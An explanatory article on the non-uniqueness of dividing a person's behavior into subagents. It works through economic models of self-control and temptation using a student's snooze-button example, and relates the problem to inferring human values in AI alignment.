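# Non-uniqueness of decomposing a person's behavior into subagents

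## What does it mean to divide a person into subagents?

A subagent is a component of a person that a theorist describes as having preferences of its own. People use the same idea when they say that one part of them wants to finish an essay while another part wants to go to bed. Economists, philosophers, psychotherapists and AI researchers have built models in which several parts with different preferences jointly produce a person's behavior. More than one such model usually fits the same person. Two modelers can agree about everything someone does, and would do, and still list different parts with different preferences. This matters to anyone who hopes to act on what a person wants, because their view of what the person wants may depend on which list they started from.

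In the evening, a student named Ana sets an alarm for six so that she can study. When it rings, she presses snooze.

Perhaps there are two Anas in succession. The evening one prefers studying at six to sleeping on, the morning one prefers the reverse, and each decides while she is in charge. Or perhaps a deliberative system and an impulsive system exist together all day. At ten in the evening the impulsive system resists early rising only weakly, so the deliberative system prevails and Ana sets the alarm. At six, in a warm bed, the impulsive system resists strongly and prevails. Or perhaps there is just Ana, who wants to study at six as much in the morning as she did the night before, but is too groggy to act on it. On this description, hitting snooze is a mistake, like a typing error.

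All three descriptions fit what Ana did, but they differ on whether any part of her wants to sleep past six. Asking her doesn't obviously help, since her answers at ten and at six are more behavior, and a modeler can fit both into any of the three descriptions.

### The terms

A *preference* is a ranking of options. A *utility function* $u$ puts numbers on the ranking, so that $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when the person ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$. Doubling every number leaves the ranking alone, so the numbers mean nothing beyond the order unless a model puts them to further use. (Adding up the utilities of two parts is such a use. It makes sense only if a gap of 5 in one part is comparable with a gap of 5 in the other.)

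A *policy* is the full map from situations to actions, where a situation includes the time of day, the past, and the *menu* of available options. Ana's policy covers what she did this morning and also what she would do with a louder alarm, with the exam tomorrow, or with the phone across the room. Nobody ever observes a whole policy. It is still the right thing to define, because even someone who knew Ana's entire policy could find more than one way to divide her into subagents, so the non-uniqueness doesn't come from a shortage of data.

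AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit offers a working test for whether a part of a person has preferences. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Kulveit counts a system as an agent if describing it this way is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a description of the cat's physics. A part in this sense can be passive and need not resemble a little person. The Alignment Forum's entry on subagents allows that the "parts" may be different sets of beliefs that one system consults one at a time.

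A *combination rule* turns the preferences of the parts into the choice of the person. Unanimity is one such rule, and so are taking turns and weighted pooling. A *decomposition*, or division, consists of the parts, the preferences of each, and the rule. If the parts have preferences $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and the rule is $F$, the policy that results is

$$\pi(s) = F(R_1, \dots, R_n;\, s)$$

for every situation $s$. Two decompositions are *observationally equivalent* when they yield the same policy in every situation under consideration. Ana's three descriptions look like this:

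| Description | Parts | Preferences | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selves in succession | Evening self, morning self | Evening self: study over sleep. Morning self: sleep over study | Taking turns |
| Two systems in competition | Deliberation, impulse | Deliberation: study over sleep. Impulse: sleep over study, with a strength that varies | The stronger pull wins |
| One agent who makes a mistake | Ana | Study over sleep | Ana does what she prefers, except when groggy |

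People who talk about "the parts of a person" tend to leave out the last column, but without it a list of parts can't be used to predict behavior. Calculating a policy from a decomposition is simple, but the policy may not identify a unique decomposition, because three things on the right-hand side can vary and a change in one may cancel a change in another.

### Four ways for two divisions to differ

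The most trivial difference between two decompositions is in their labels. One modeler calls a subagent the "evening self", another calls it "the planner", and everything else is the same.

Two divisions can also have the same number of parts and the same rule but assign different preferences. Suppose Ana's two selves take turns and she only sets alarms in the evening, so the morning self never controls whether the alarm is set. A modeler may suppose that the morning self resents the alarm, or that it is glad of the alarm but wishes it were weaker. Ana's policy is the same either way, because a part's preference about something it never controls doesn't affect what the person does.

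Some differences in preference do affect behavior. In a passage on Kaj Sotala's work, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes a student rather like Ana. One subagent carries the parents' pressure to become a doctor, while another wants to drop out and become a musician and is strong enough to make studying mysteriously impossible. Ana's snooze might come from a part that wants sleep or from a part that wants out of her degree. These hypotheses predict different behavior on a morning when she has set the alarm for band practice, so someone who knew her policy could tell them apart.

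The number of parts can vary too. Ana's deliberation can be split into ambition and a fear of disappointing her parents. If the two together pull as hard as deliberation did alone, and the rule for combining parts adds up their pulls, she behaves exactly as before. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai (2009) described a toy agent for which it is unclear whether the right number is one or two. An unconscious "master" wants health, sex, status and power but cannot act directly. It can only reward or punish a conscious "slave" with pleasure and pain and rewrite what the slave values, so the slave may become sincerely obsessed with number theory because mathematics brings status. Dai then asked whose preferences someone should extract from this agent. If the agent is one individual, the master's goals are the real ones and the love of mathematics is a subroutine. If there are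 two, one could take the slave's side because only the slave is conscious, but the slave's values change with time and circumstance, so the answer would depend on when one asked. One could also look for a compromise between the two, though Dai admitted he did not really understand the rationale for this option.

Finally, the rule for combining preferences can vary while the parts and their preferences stay the same. Suppose deliberation rates getting up at 5 and sleeping on at 0, while impulse rates getting up at 0 and sleeping on at 8. Under an adding rule, Ana takes the option with the highest total, so she sleeps on. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the part with more at stake decides. Impulse has 8 at stake and deliberation has 5, so she sleeps on again. More generally, if one part favors $x$ by $a$ and the other favors $y$ by $b$, both rules select $x$ when $a$ is larger than $b$ and $y$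 when it is smaller. Ties aside, we therefore can't tell the rules apart from choices between two options.

Suppose Ana can also take one ten-minute snooze, which deliberation rates at 4 and impulse at 5. The totals are then 5 for getting up, 9 for the short snooze and 8 for sleeping on, so under the adding rule Ana compromises and takes the short snooze. Under winner-takes-all, impulse still has the most at stake and she sleeps on. Because models that are equivalent over one range of situations can differ over a wider one, any claim of equivalence has to state the range it covers.

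### When do two divisions really conflict?

Two divisions of Ana into subagents are incompatible if they disagree about whether some part of her holds a given preference, or about what would serve her. If they agree on both, they may still differ in notation or mechanism, but they are not disagreeing about Ana.

The words "some part" don't name a particular part, so merely relabeling the parts counts as harmless, as it should. The three descriptions of Ana count as incompatible. Some part of her prefers sleeping past six if she is two selves or two systems, but not if she is one agent making a mistake. The two-selves and two-systems descriptions also differ on whether any part of her has that preference at ten in the evening.

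The choice of description also affects whether an app that disables the snooze button would serve Ana. If she is one agent making a mistake, the app corrects it and nobody loses, but if she is two selves, the app helps one overrule the other. Only the second description raises the question of whether one self may bind another when the two want different things, which the psychologist Paul Bloom (2008) asks in *First Person Plural*, along with whether employers and policy makers should get involved. The choice of description also matters beyond individual people. *A Phylogeny of Agents*, an essay on the many ways of describing agency, gives the example of a fully automated firm made of many AI systems, which can count as aligned and misaligned at the same time, depending on the type of agency an observer ascribes to it.

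Two divisions can agree that some part of Ana wants to get up but disagree about what a helper should do. Suppose we split deliberation, which favors getting up, into ambition and fear of her parents, which both favor it too. Some part of Ana wants to get up under either division, but a helper who gave each part one vote would see a tie before the split and a two-to-one majority for getting up after it. Divisions with quite different parts can also agree about what to do. If the building is on fire, waking Ana serves her on all three descriptions.

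Two people can also count different numbers of selves in the same person without contradicting each other. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes between personas, which emerge from mental processes, and the substrate underneath them. Several personas can be in conflict within one unified substrate. Someone who counts one substrate and someone who counts four personas may then both be right.

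A skeptic might doubt that the first question has an answer. Commenters on Dai's post had an early version of this dispute. One pointed out that physics contains no preferences, so ascribing them to a physical system is always interpretation. Another wrote that "One agent's bias is another agent's heuristic", and that the two agents might be physically the same. A third replied that a thermostat's physics so plainly approximates the pursuit of a set temperature that little interpretation is needed. That seems fair for one thermostat, but it does much less to settle how many thermostats there are. A heater that switches on below 18 degrees and a cooler that switches on above 22 keep a room exactly as one device with a target band of 18 to 22 would. You couldn't tell from the temperature record whether the room has two controllers with one goal each or a single controller with a band.

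### Where talk of parts comes from

Plato argued from inner conflict to a soul with several parts, and Freud divided the mind into id, ego and superego. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed building a mind from much smaller parts, many simple processes he called agents, each "mindless by itself". Most of these are too simple to be subagents in the sense defined above. His larger agencies come closer. In one example, Work holds off Sleep by stirring up Anger with a fantasy about a rival. The same year, the social theorist Jon Elster published *The Multiple Self*, a collection of essays by philosophers, psychologists and economists on whether the self is divided "without metaphor", and whether tools made for conflicts between people also work for conflicts within one person.

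In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) expected people to stop writing programs step by step and instead express their intentions to powerful software that would work out the rest. He cautioned that "our goals themselves are ambiguous," and warned against thinking that we know what we want and merely can't express it clearly enough. That thought presupposes an inner self with well-defined wishes that better communication would reveal.

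Alignment researchers took up multi-part models for much the same reason. If an AI system is to learn what a person wants, someone has to specify what kind of thing it should look for, but Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, found that AI safety researchers had proposed contradictory theories of what human values are. Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Sequence introduction*, calls the picture of a human as one agent with beliefs and goals a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to affect the outcome. The picture fails in cases of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, which Sotala explains as subagents disagreeing about what to do.

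Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, raises a further, formal problem that a person may lack a well-behaved utility function even if every part has one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players repeat the game and the sequence of outcomes is treated as one agent's choices, those choices generally don't fit any well-behaved preference. Kulveit expects people to look more coherent in narrow domains, where one subsystem dominates, and less coherent where very different subsystems meet. For example, many people trade money, free time and friendship against each other at very different rates in different situations. He presents all this as a best guess and warns that he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience.

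Kulveit also finds the existing models unsatisfactory. Psychologists' subpersonalities seem to him almost fully human, so using them to explain a human doesn't help an alignment researcher much. Many of Minsky's agents are too simple, about as complex as a logic gate. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit still says that the field lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents composed of agents. Game theory, he tells Filan, handles agents on the same level. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of aggregating preferences, does go from the members to the group, but it typically produces a decision or a contract rather than the agent he wants.

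One commenter on the 2018 post was more optimistic. The commenter wrote that it would be good news if a mind really is a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, because aligning an AI with a collection is not too hard once someone has found a fair way to divide things among its members. That may well be right when we already know who the members are, but we have no such list for Ana.

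## How does dividing a person by time differ from dividing by faculty?

Economists have built formal models from the first two descriptions of Ana. A *temporal division* splits her into two successive selves, and a *faculty division* splits her into two systems that exist side by side. The models differ in which part of her wants to sleep past six, and when. They still often predict the same behavior, and finding a choice for which their predictions differ takes some care.

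### Selves that take turns

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) began the modern work on dividing a person by time. In models like his, today's self and tomorrow's self rank the options differently. Today's self controls only the menu, from which tomorrow's self will take whatever she likes best. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) describes today's self as wanting to "game" her future self. To do that, she has to predict her future self correctly, and economists call a person who predicts correctly *sophisticated*. A *naive* Ana sets her alarm, assumes she will still want to get up, and sees no reason to hide the phone.

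Only some ways of discounting the future produce two selves. If each hour of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same percentage, the values of sleeping in and studying grow by the same factor between ten in the evening and six in the morning, so Ana still prefers at six whichever she preferred at ten. Her preference can reverse only if the last hours of delay shrink a reward's value by a larger percentage than the earlier ones.

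The economist David Laibson's *quasi-hyperbolic discounting* is the simplest way to get this. At time $t$ the person maximizes

$$u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

where $u_t$ is what she enjoys at time $t$, $\delta$ is ordinary patience, and $\beta$, a number below 1, marks down everything that isn't happening now. Let $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$. Sleeping on is worth 10 to Ana while she does it, and studying is worth 15, which she collects later in the day. In the evening both rewards lie ahead, so she compares $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ with $0.6 \times 15 = 9$ and wants to study. At six the sleep is immediate and the benefit of studying still isn't, so she compares 10 with 9 and presses snooze. A sophisticated Ana sees this coming and will pay in the evening for the app that disables the snooze button.

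In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues instead for a smooth hyperbolic curve, on which a reward of size $A$ at a delay of $D$ is worth $A/(1+kD)$. Suppose $k = 0.1$ per hour and Ana collects the benefit of studying at two in the afternoon. At ten in the evening, sleeping on is worth $10/1.8 \approx 5.6$ and studying $15/2.6 \approx 5.8$. At six in the morning, they are worth 10 and $15/1.8 \approx 8.3$. The curves cross at midnight, when both options are worth 6.25. If Ana woke at two in the morning, this curve predicts that she would switch the app off, whereas with Laibson's weights she would leave it on, because the extra sleep is still in the future.

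Ainslie calls the parts *interests*. An interest is, roughly, the set of a person's motives and habits that serve one kind of reward, and he sorts interests partly by how long each tends to prevail. An interest that prevails now has to bargain with those that will prevail later, and Ainslie explains willpower by this bargaining. If Ana takes this morning's choice as a sign of what she will do on other mornings, her choice affects more than one hour of study. With Laibson's weights, which make the arithmetic easiest, snoozing today and tomorrow is worth $10 + 6 = 16$ to her at six, and studying on both days is worth $9 + 9 = 18$, so she gets up. She does this without an app or a separate faculty of self-control. Ainslie prefers hyperbolic curves here partly because they stay relatively high at long delays, so future mornings count for more.

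### A planner and a doer at the same time

In an essay published by Chicago Booth, the economist Richard Thaler traces his interest in self-control to an evening when he took away a bowl of cashews before dinner and his guests were happy about it. Their reaction is odd on the usual view of choice, since anyone who wanted to stop eating nuts could have stopped.

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, criticized Strotz and others for discussing inconsistency and commitment without dealing directly with self-control. Their model gives one person two sets of preferences at the same time. The *planner* considers the person's whole life, while the *doer* cares only about the present. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) calls the doer "myopic" in its background paper on Thaler's Nobel prize. The planner can control the doer by removing an option, such as cashews,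 or by making indulgence less pleasant, for instance through guilt.

In this model the planner and the doer are both present at six o'clock, when they disagree about the alarm. They don't disagree about it at ten the evening before, because a doer who cares only about the present has no view on what happens at six. The model doesn't assign them to parts of the brain, though neuroscientists have since looked for the two systems in brain scans. Shefrin (2025) still contrasts this two-system approach with the game-theoretic one, in which successive selves play against each other. Ainslie treats the planner and the doer as interests too.

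In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *dual-self model*, a long-run self can get a short-run self to give up a pleasure, but at a cost. *Timing and Self‐Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) describes the short-run self in the standard version as caring only about the current period. Suppose control costs 0.6 for every unit of present pleasure given up. At six, the short-run self gets 10 from sleeping on and nothing yet from studying. Getting her out of bed costs $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so the long-run self nets $15 - 6 = 9$ from studying and 10 from giving in, and she gives in. The evening before, she would have paid for the app, because with no button to resist she gets the full 15.

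The number 0.6 can therefore represent either a discount on the future or the effort willpower takes. In both cases, Ana commits herself in advance to getting up if she can. Otherwise, at six o'clock, sleeping on is worth 10 to her and getting up is worth 9, so she stays in bed.

### One Ana who feels tempted

Gul and Pesendorfer obtained the same behavior with no selves at all. Their example is a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning, knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon, and picks a vegetarian restaurant. They start from how such a person ranks *menus*, where ordinary choice theory starts from how she ranks meals. If the ranking of menus meets four conditions, they prove, then the value of a menu $A$ is

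$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

Here $u$ measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. If she chooses $x$, the cost of self-control is the gap in $v$ between the most tempting option on the menu and $x$. She chooses the option that maximizes $u + v$, a compromise between the two.

Three of the conditions are standard consistency requirements. The fourth, *Set Betweenness*, requires that when two menus are merged, the person ranks the merged menu between the two or level with one of them. The rationale is that an option she doesn't choose can only hurt her, by tempting her, and that only the most tempting option does so.

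For Ana, let $u$ be 15 for studying and 10 for sleeping on, and let $v$ be 0 for studying and 6 for sleeping on. With the snooze button available, $u + v$ is 15 for studying and 16 for sleeping on, so she sleeps on. The menu is then worth $16 - 6 = 10$. Without the button it is worth 15, and these are the same figures as in the dual-self model.

In this model, Ana stays the same overnight. Her preferences are over pairs of a menu and a choice from it. In the evening and in the morning alike, she prefers pressing the button (10) to resisting it (9), given that it works. Her favorite option is to study with no button to resist (15), and she still prefers this while she is pressing snooze.

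| Model | Who prefers sleeping past six? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Strotz, Laibson | The self in charge at six | At six |
| Ainslie | An interest in sleep | It prevails from midnight on, with the numbers above |
| Shefrin and Thaler | The doer, while the planner disagrees | At six |
| Fudenberg and Levine | The short-run self, while the long-run self disagrees | At six |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Ana, provided the button works | Evening and morning alike |

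The difference in the last row also affects whether the app clearly makes her better off. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that in Strotz's model, a change is a clear improvement only if every self is better off, so removing an option can never be one. In their own model, removing an unwanted temptation makes the person unambiguously better off.

### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

If resisting instead subtracts only $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ from the value of studying, studying nets $15 - 4 = 11$, which beats 10, so Ana gets up. She would still prefer to have the button removed, since getting up is worth 15 to her without a struggle and 11 with one. An ex-smoker who hasn't smoked for years might support a smoking ban for the same reason.

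A simple temporal model predicts no such payment, because commitment in that model is worth paying for only when it changes what the person later does. If $\beta$ rises to 0.7, the morning self compares 10 with 10.5 and gets up. The evening self then gets what she wants whether or not the button works, so she has no reason to spend anything on disabling it.

If Ana pays to avoid a temptation she would have resisted, that is evidence against simple temporal selves, but if she pays only when she would have given in, her behavior is compatible with both temporal selves and the temptation model. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) note in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that, in finite settings, their temptation model covers all the behavior that time-inconsistent models generate and also allows for self-control. When resisting is so hard that the person never resists, the model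 predicts the same behavior as Strotz's.

The models also react differently to small changes. If the original 0.6 is kept but the pleasure of sleeping on falls from 9.1 to 8.9, Ana gets out of bed in the temporal model, because studying is worth 9 to her morning self. What she gets from the open menu (before discounting) then jumps from 9.1 to 15. In the temptation model she gets up in both cases, and the value of the menu rises only from 9.54 to 9.66. Jumps of this kind make Strotz's model awkward to work with. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows that Strotz's model may not even be well defined in problems with infinitely many choices, and proposes an approximation that no data could distinguish from it.

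### When giving in is random

A temporal theorist can recover the payment by dropping the assumption that Ana knows which morning self will turn up. Suppose the morning self resists with probability 0.2 and otherwise sleeps on. The open menu is then worth

$$0.2 \times 15 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$$

to Ana in the evening, exactly what it was worth when she always resisted at a cost of 4. She would pay the same 4 to remove the button.

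Dekel and Lipman (2012) prove in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* that whenever Gul and Pesendorfer's formula fits a person's ranking of menus, a model with random Strotz selves fits the same ranking. Their construction gives the morning self the utility $v + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A high draw means a mild temptation. For Ana with a resistance cost of 4, studying is worth $15\alpha$ to the morning self and sleeping on is worth $4 + 10\alpha$. She therefore studies when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.8, which happens one time in five.

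The two models predict the same preferences over all menus, including menus of gambles, so asking Ana more about which menus she prefers would not tell them apart. Observing what she does at six would, because she gets up every morning in the costly-resistance model but oversleeps four mornings in five in the random model. Dekel and Lipman show that choices from menus distinguish the two models in general. If the models agree about what a person picks from each menu, and about how she ranks the options when she has no choice, then she wants commitment more in the costly-resistance model, because commitment also spares her the effort of resisting temptation.

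Both kinds of data are necessary. Choices from menus alone don't generally separate the models, and assuming that later choices can be inferred from the earlier ranking of menus would beg the question. Dekel and Lipman criticize much of the earlier work on temptation for making that assumption.

The cost of resisting may also vary. Suppose it is 8 on half of Ana's mornings and 3 on the other half. She gives in when the cost is 8 and gets 10, and she studies when it is 3 and nets 12. The average is 11 again, but now she gets up half the time. Dekel and Lipman show that one can keep splitting the cost this way indefinitely, which yields infinitely many temptation models with the same ranking of menus but different predictions for the morning. By contrast, if a random Strotz model fits the ranking of menus, that ranking fixes the probabilities of its selves' preferences.

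The absence of selves from Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't settle much either, because a theorist can add them without changing any of its numbers. Dekel and Lipman report that Bénabou and Pycia had earlier rewritten the formula as a costly battle for control between a present and a future self.

### An experiment with a story

To tell who is right about a given person, we need to know both that she prefers to have the temptation removed and what she does when it isn't. We can rarely observe both in ordinary life, because people who get the commitment they want never face the choice. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (2018), the economist Séverine Toussaert found a way to observe both. She recruited 120 people at New York University for a tedious task, in which they spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, without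 warning, they had to enter the last number shown, and they earned $2 for each correct answer.

The temptation was gossip. Each participant first wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Reading it during the task meant giving up the payment for one of the five answers. Toussaert asked everyone to rank three menus: no access to the story, certain access to it, or the chance to decide during the task. She then used a lottery that gave people the open choice at least half the time, whatever they had ranked first. (Better-ranked menus had better odds in the other half, so it still paid to be honest.)

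Forty-three of the 120 people, or 36 percent, ranked "no access" first, the open choice second and certain access last. This is Ana's ranking when resisting lowers her utility by 4. Random answers would have produced it about 8 percent of the time. Since the lottery gave people no strict reason to report a tie, Toussaert also asked how many cents they would pay, or how many extra minutes they would work, for a menu they had ranked higher. The share fell to 23 percent when counting only people who backed up the whole ranking this way. Only three people gave the ranking that a simple temporal model predicts, with no access first and the other two menus tied.

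Only one of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 of them who went on to face the open choice, only one read it, compared with 15 of the 60 other participants who faced that choice.

This is strong evidence against the simple temporal model, at least for this task. It also casts doubt on random giving-in. On average, the 43 valued "no access" 14 cents more than the open choice, and the open choice 31 cents more than certain access. If fear of giving in explained all of the 14 cents, they should have expected to give in about 31 percent of the time (14 cents out of the total 45), though this figure is rough because the price list stopped at 50 cents. But 28 of the 43 said they were very unlikely to read the story. Those who were less sure weren't willing to pay more for commitment, while those who were curious about the story would pay 20 cents,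 compared with 7 cents for those who weren't.

The evidence is mixed. Toussaert estimated how much money each person expected to lose by giving in. On average, this was close to what they would pay for commitment, as we would expect if people give in at random. But the two amounts were almost uncorrelated across individuals, though the sample was too small to rule out a large correlation.

She also tested whether resisting temptation itself hurt performance. Of those who had no access to the story, 52 percent got all five answers right, compared with 32 percent of those who had the choice. Part of that gap could reflect differences between the people who ended up with each menu, and after she adjusted for these the effect was only marginally significant. A struggle with temptation would explain the gap, although the experiment couldn't reliably detect small differences.

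Some of the initial rankings conflict with Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Forty-one people ranked the open choice above both alternatives and eight ranked it below both, and the model's Set Betweenness axiom rules out both patterns. Someone unsure of her future tastes may want to keep her options open, and someone prone to guilt may find it worse to read the story when she could have refrained than when she had no choice.

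Toussaert cautions that everything in her experiment happened within two hours, in a laboratory with no other distractions, and that giving in had an explicit price. She suggests that models of present bias may do better when decisions are far apart and life is less predictable, conditions that seem closer to Ana's week than to a lab session. The two-faculty model and the model of one tempted person both predict that people will pay to avoid a temptation they would have resisted, so the result doesn't favor either.

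### How finely can time divide a person?

Ana has had two temporal selves so far because the story had two moments. Suppose instead that each press of the snooze button gives her ten minutes of sleep, and that she can press it six times before seven. Each ten minutes is worth 4 to her as sleep and would be worth 5 as study later in the day, and $\beta$ is still 0.6.

One modeler treats the whole hour as a single "now" with one morning self. Sleeping until seven is worth $6 \times 4 = 24$ to her and an hour of study is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, so she wants to sleep until seven and does.

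Another modeler gives each press its own self. The six o'clock self compares 4 now with $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ later, and presses. The self at ten past and every self after her do the same, so Ana again sleeps until seven. The six o'clock self values this at $4 + 0.6 \times 20 = 16$, less than the 18 from getting up at once. She would most like to snooze once and then get up, which she values at $4 + 0.6 \times 25 = 19$, but the later selves won't carry out that plan.

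The two modelers agree about what Ana does with her snooze button but disagree about whether, at six, any part of her would rather sleep until seven than get up. Giving her a single choice at six between those two options could distinguish the two models, because the single morning self would sleep and the six o'clock self would get up. Without that choice, whether part of her prefers to sleep until seven depends on how long the modeler takes "now" to last.

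Faculty models can have the same trouble, because if the short-run self cares only about the current period, the modeler has to define a period. If the pleasure of snoozing starts one period after the button press, she gains nothing in the current period by pressing, so the temptation disappears. Fudenberg and Levine found that the standard dual-self model is "excessively sensitive" to idle periods that a modeler inserts between decisions. They show that the problem goes away if the short-run self also cares somewhat about the future.

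Dividing a person by time can go as far as one self for each decision point. Game theorists represent a problem as a tree with a branching point, or *move*, wherever someone has to choose. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) defines a strategy as an assignment of a choice to every move. A theorist can therefore take any strategy, put a separate self at each move, and have that self prefer the choice the strategy assigns there. If Ana snoozes at six and gets up at ten past, the first self wanted sleep and the second wanted to study. If she does the reverse, the theorist swaps their preferences.

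A division this fine fits everything Ana could possibly do, so it predicts nothing. Laibson's model avoids this because one formula, with the same $\beta$ and $\delta$ throughout, determines every self's preferences. A theorist can therefore use the choices of Monday's selves to narrow down what Tuesday's selves could want. Without the shared formula, each decision would introduce a new self whose preferences are unknown until she chooses.

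## Can incompatible sets of parts produce exactly the same choices?

Different sets of a few stable parts can produce exactly the same choices, even if each part has one consistent ranking of the options and never makes a mistake, and everyone agrees on the combination rule. We can write down examples for at least three rules. This is more worrying than the non-uniqueness that arises when a theorist gives Ana a new self at every decision, because that approach can fit anything she does and nobody would expect the fit to be unique.

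### Parts that take charge at random

In a *random utility model*, a person makes each choice using one ranking of the options, drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution over rankings. In *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2026) writes that the rankings may belong to different people in a population or to one person whose preference varies with an unobserved state. In the second case, each ranking is a part, and the combination rule is a lottery that selects which part makes each choice.

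Say Ana can spend a free Saturday playing guitar, studying, sleeping in or visiting her parents. Two modelers each give her two parts, and each part is in charge half the time. The rankings run from best to worst:

| | Guitar part | Study part |
|---|---|---|
| First division | guitar, study, sleep, parents | study, guitar, parents, sleep |
| Second division | guitar, study, parents, sleep | study, guitar, sleep, parents |

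Peter Fishburn published rankings with this pattern in 1998, and Turansick's *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021) builds on them. We can check that the two divisions are observationally equivalent by going through the eleven menus that have at least two options.

Four menus include both guitar and study. The part in charge picks its favorite, so under either division Ana plays guitar half the time and studies the other half. Six menus include only one of the two. Every part ranks both guitar and study above sleep and parents, so Ana always picks whichever one is offered. The last menu offers only sleep and parents. In each division one part prefers to sleep and the other prefers to visit her parents, so she does each half the time.

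All the probabilities match. No choice of Ana's, and no number of them, reveals whether the part that loves guitar would rather sleep in or see her parents. The question only affects what she does when guitar and study are both unavailable, and then her choice doesn't show which part was in charge. It would help to see the same part choose from two menus on the same morning, one with guitar and study and the other with sleep and parents. (*Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) uses joint choices of this kind to recover a hidden distribution of preferences.)

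Turansick explains the problem with a diagram of flows, which follows each ranking as its options are removed one at a time, starting with the best. In Ana's case, every ranking reaches a stage where only sleep and parents remain. Half of the probability arrives there from rankings with study second, and half from rankings with guitar second. Half then goes to rankings with sleep third, and half to rankings with parents third. Choice frequencies determine how much probability flows along each route, but not which inflow continues along which outflow. Similarly, counting the cars on each of the four roads at a crossroads doesn't show where the cars from the north went.

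The number of parts isn't fixed either. Ana still makes the same choices if each of the four rankings in the table is in charge a quarter of the time. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, work out a case with unequal probabilities, using voters instead of parts. Applied to one person, the two rankings from a first division are in charge with probability 1/4 each, and the two from a second division with probabilities 3/8 and 1/8. The ranking with probability 3/8 could be in charge anywhere from 1/4 to 5/8 of the time without changing the choice data, if the other probabilities change to match. The person has three parts when that ranking is in charge 1/4 of the time and two when it is in charge 5/8 of the time.

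Caradonna and Turansick prove a general result: two distributions over rankings give the same choice probabilities on every menu exactly when a finite sequence of operations they call Ryser swaps turns one into the other. A Ryser swap starts with two rankings that agree on which options make up the top group but disagree about the order within that group and about the order of the rest. It moves equal amounts of probability from these two rankings to the two formed by exchanging their orderings of the remaining options. This changes which choices from different menus occur together within a part, but not how often each option is chosen from each menu.

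This can't happen with three options or fewer, so an example needs at least four. With four or more it's common. Turansick reports a result of McClellon's that if every possible ranking has some chance of being in charge, a different distribution always fits the same data. The data may not even fix which rankings are in use, since Ana's two divisions have none in common. Turansick proves that, given choice probabilities for every menu, the list of rankings is unique only when their probabilities are unique too. (Lin discusses restrictions on the parts' preferences that bring uniqueness back, such as requiring every part to rank gambles by expected utility.)

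The choice data still determine a good deal about the parts. For each option, they determine how often a given set of options, and no others, ranks above it. *Attention Overload* (2021) notes that this is enough to calculate how often the option comes first, second or last, and how often it beats another option. Under both of Ana's divisions, for example, sleep comes third half the time and last half the time.

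The two divisions have the same totals and are equivalent for every menu, but which part prefers what still matters when an event or plan singles out one part. Suppose Ana finishes her degree and the study part disappears. On a Saturday when she can't play guitar, the first division predicts that she will sleep in, and the second predicts that she will visit her parents. Even while the study part exists, a friend who wanted to do something nice for the guitar part wouldn't know which of the two it would prefer.

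### Parts that must all agree

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth begins *Why Subagents?* with someone choosing a pizza. This person prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. But they won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. This isn't indifference, since an indifferent person would be willing to swap back and forth for free.

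A committee of two can describe someone who always prefers to keep what they have in this way, though no ordinary utility function can. One member prefers having pepperoni and ignores mushrooms, and the other prefers having mushrooms and ignores pepperoni. The person makes a swap only if neither member objects, so they will add mushrooms to a pepperoni pizza but won't replace the pepperoni with mushrooms.

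Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any *consistent* preferences, meaning preferences without a cycle. (Someone with a cycle might pay to go from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.) The argument relies on *order dimension*. Each committee member has an axis, and each option is a point that sits higher on a member's axis the more that member likes it. The person must accept a swap from one option to another exactly when the new option is higher on every axis. The order dimension is the smallest number of axes that works, which is also the size of the smallest possible committee. If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is always enough.

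The pizza preference has order dimension 2. If rankings can't have ties, there is also only one possible committee. Every member must rank plain cheese last and the pizza with both toppings first, because the person will trade plain cheese for any other pizza, and any other pizza for the one with both toppings. Members can differ only in how they rank pepperoni and mushroom. At least one must prefer pepperoni and at least one must prefer mushroom, or else the committee would agree to a trade that the person refuses.

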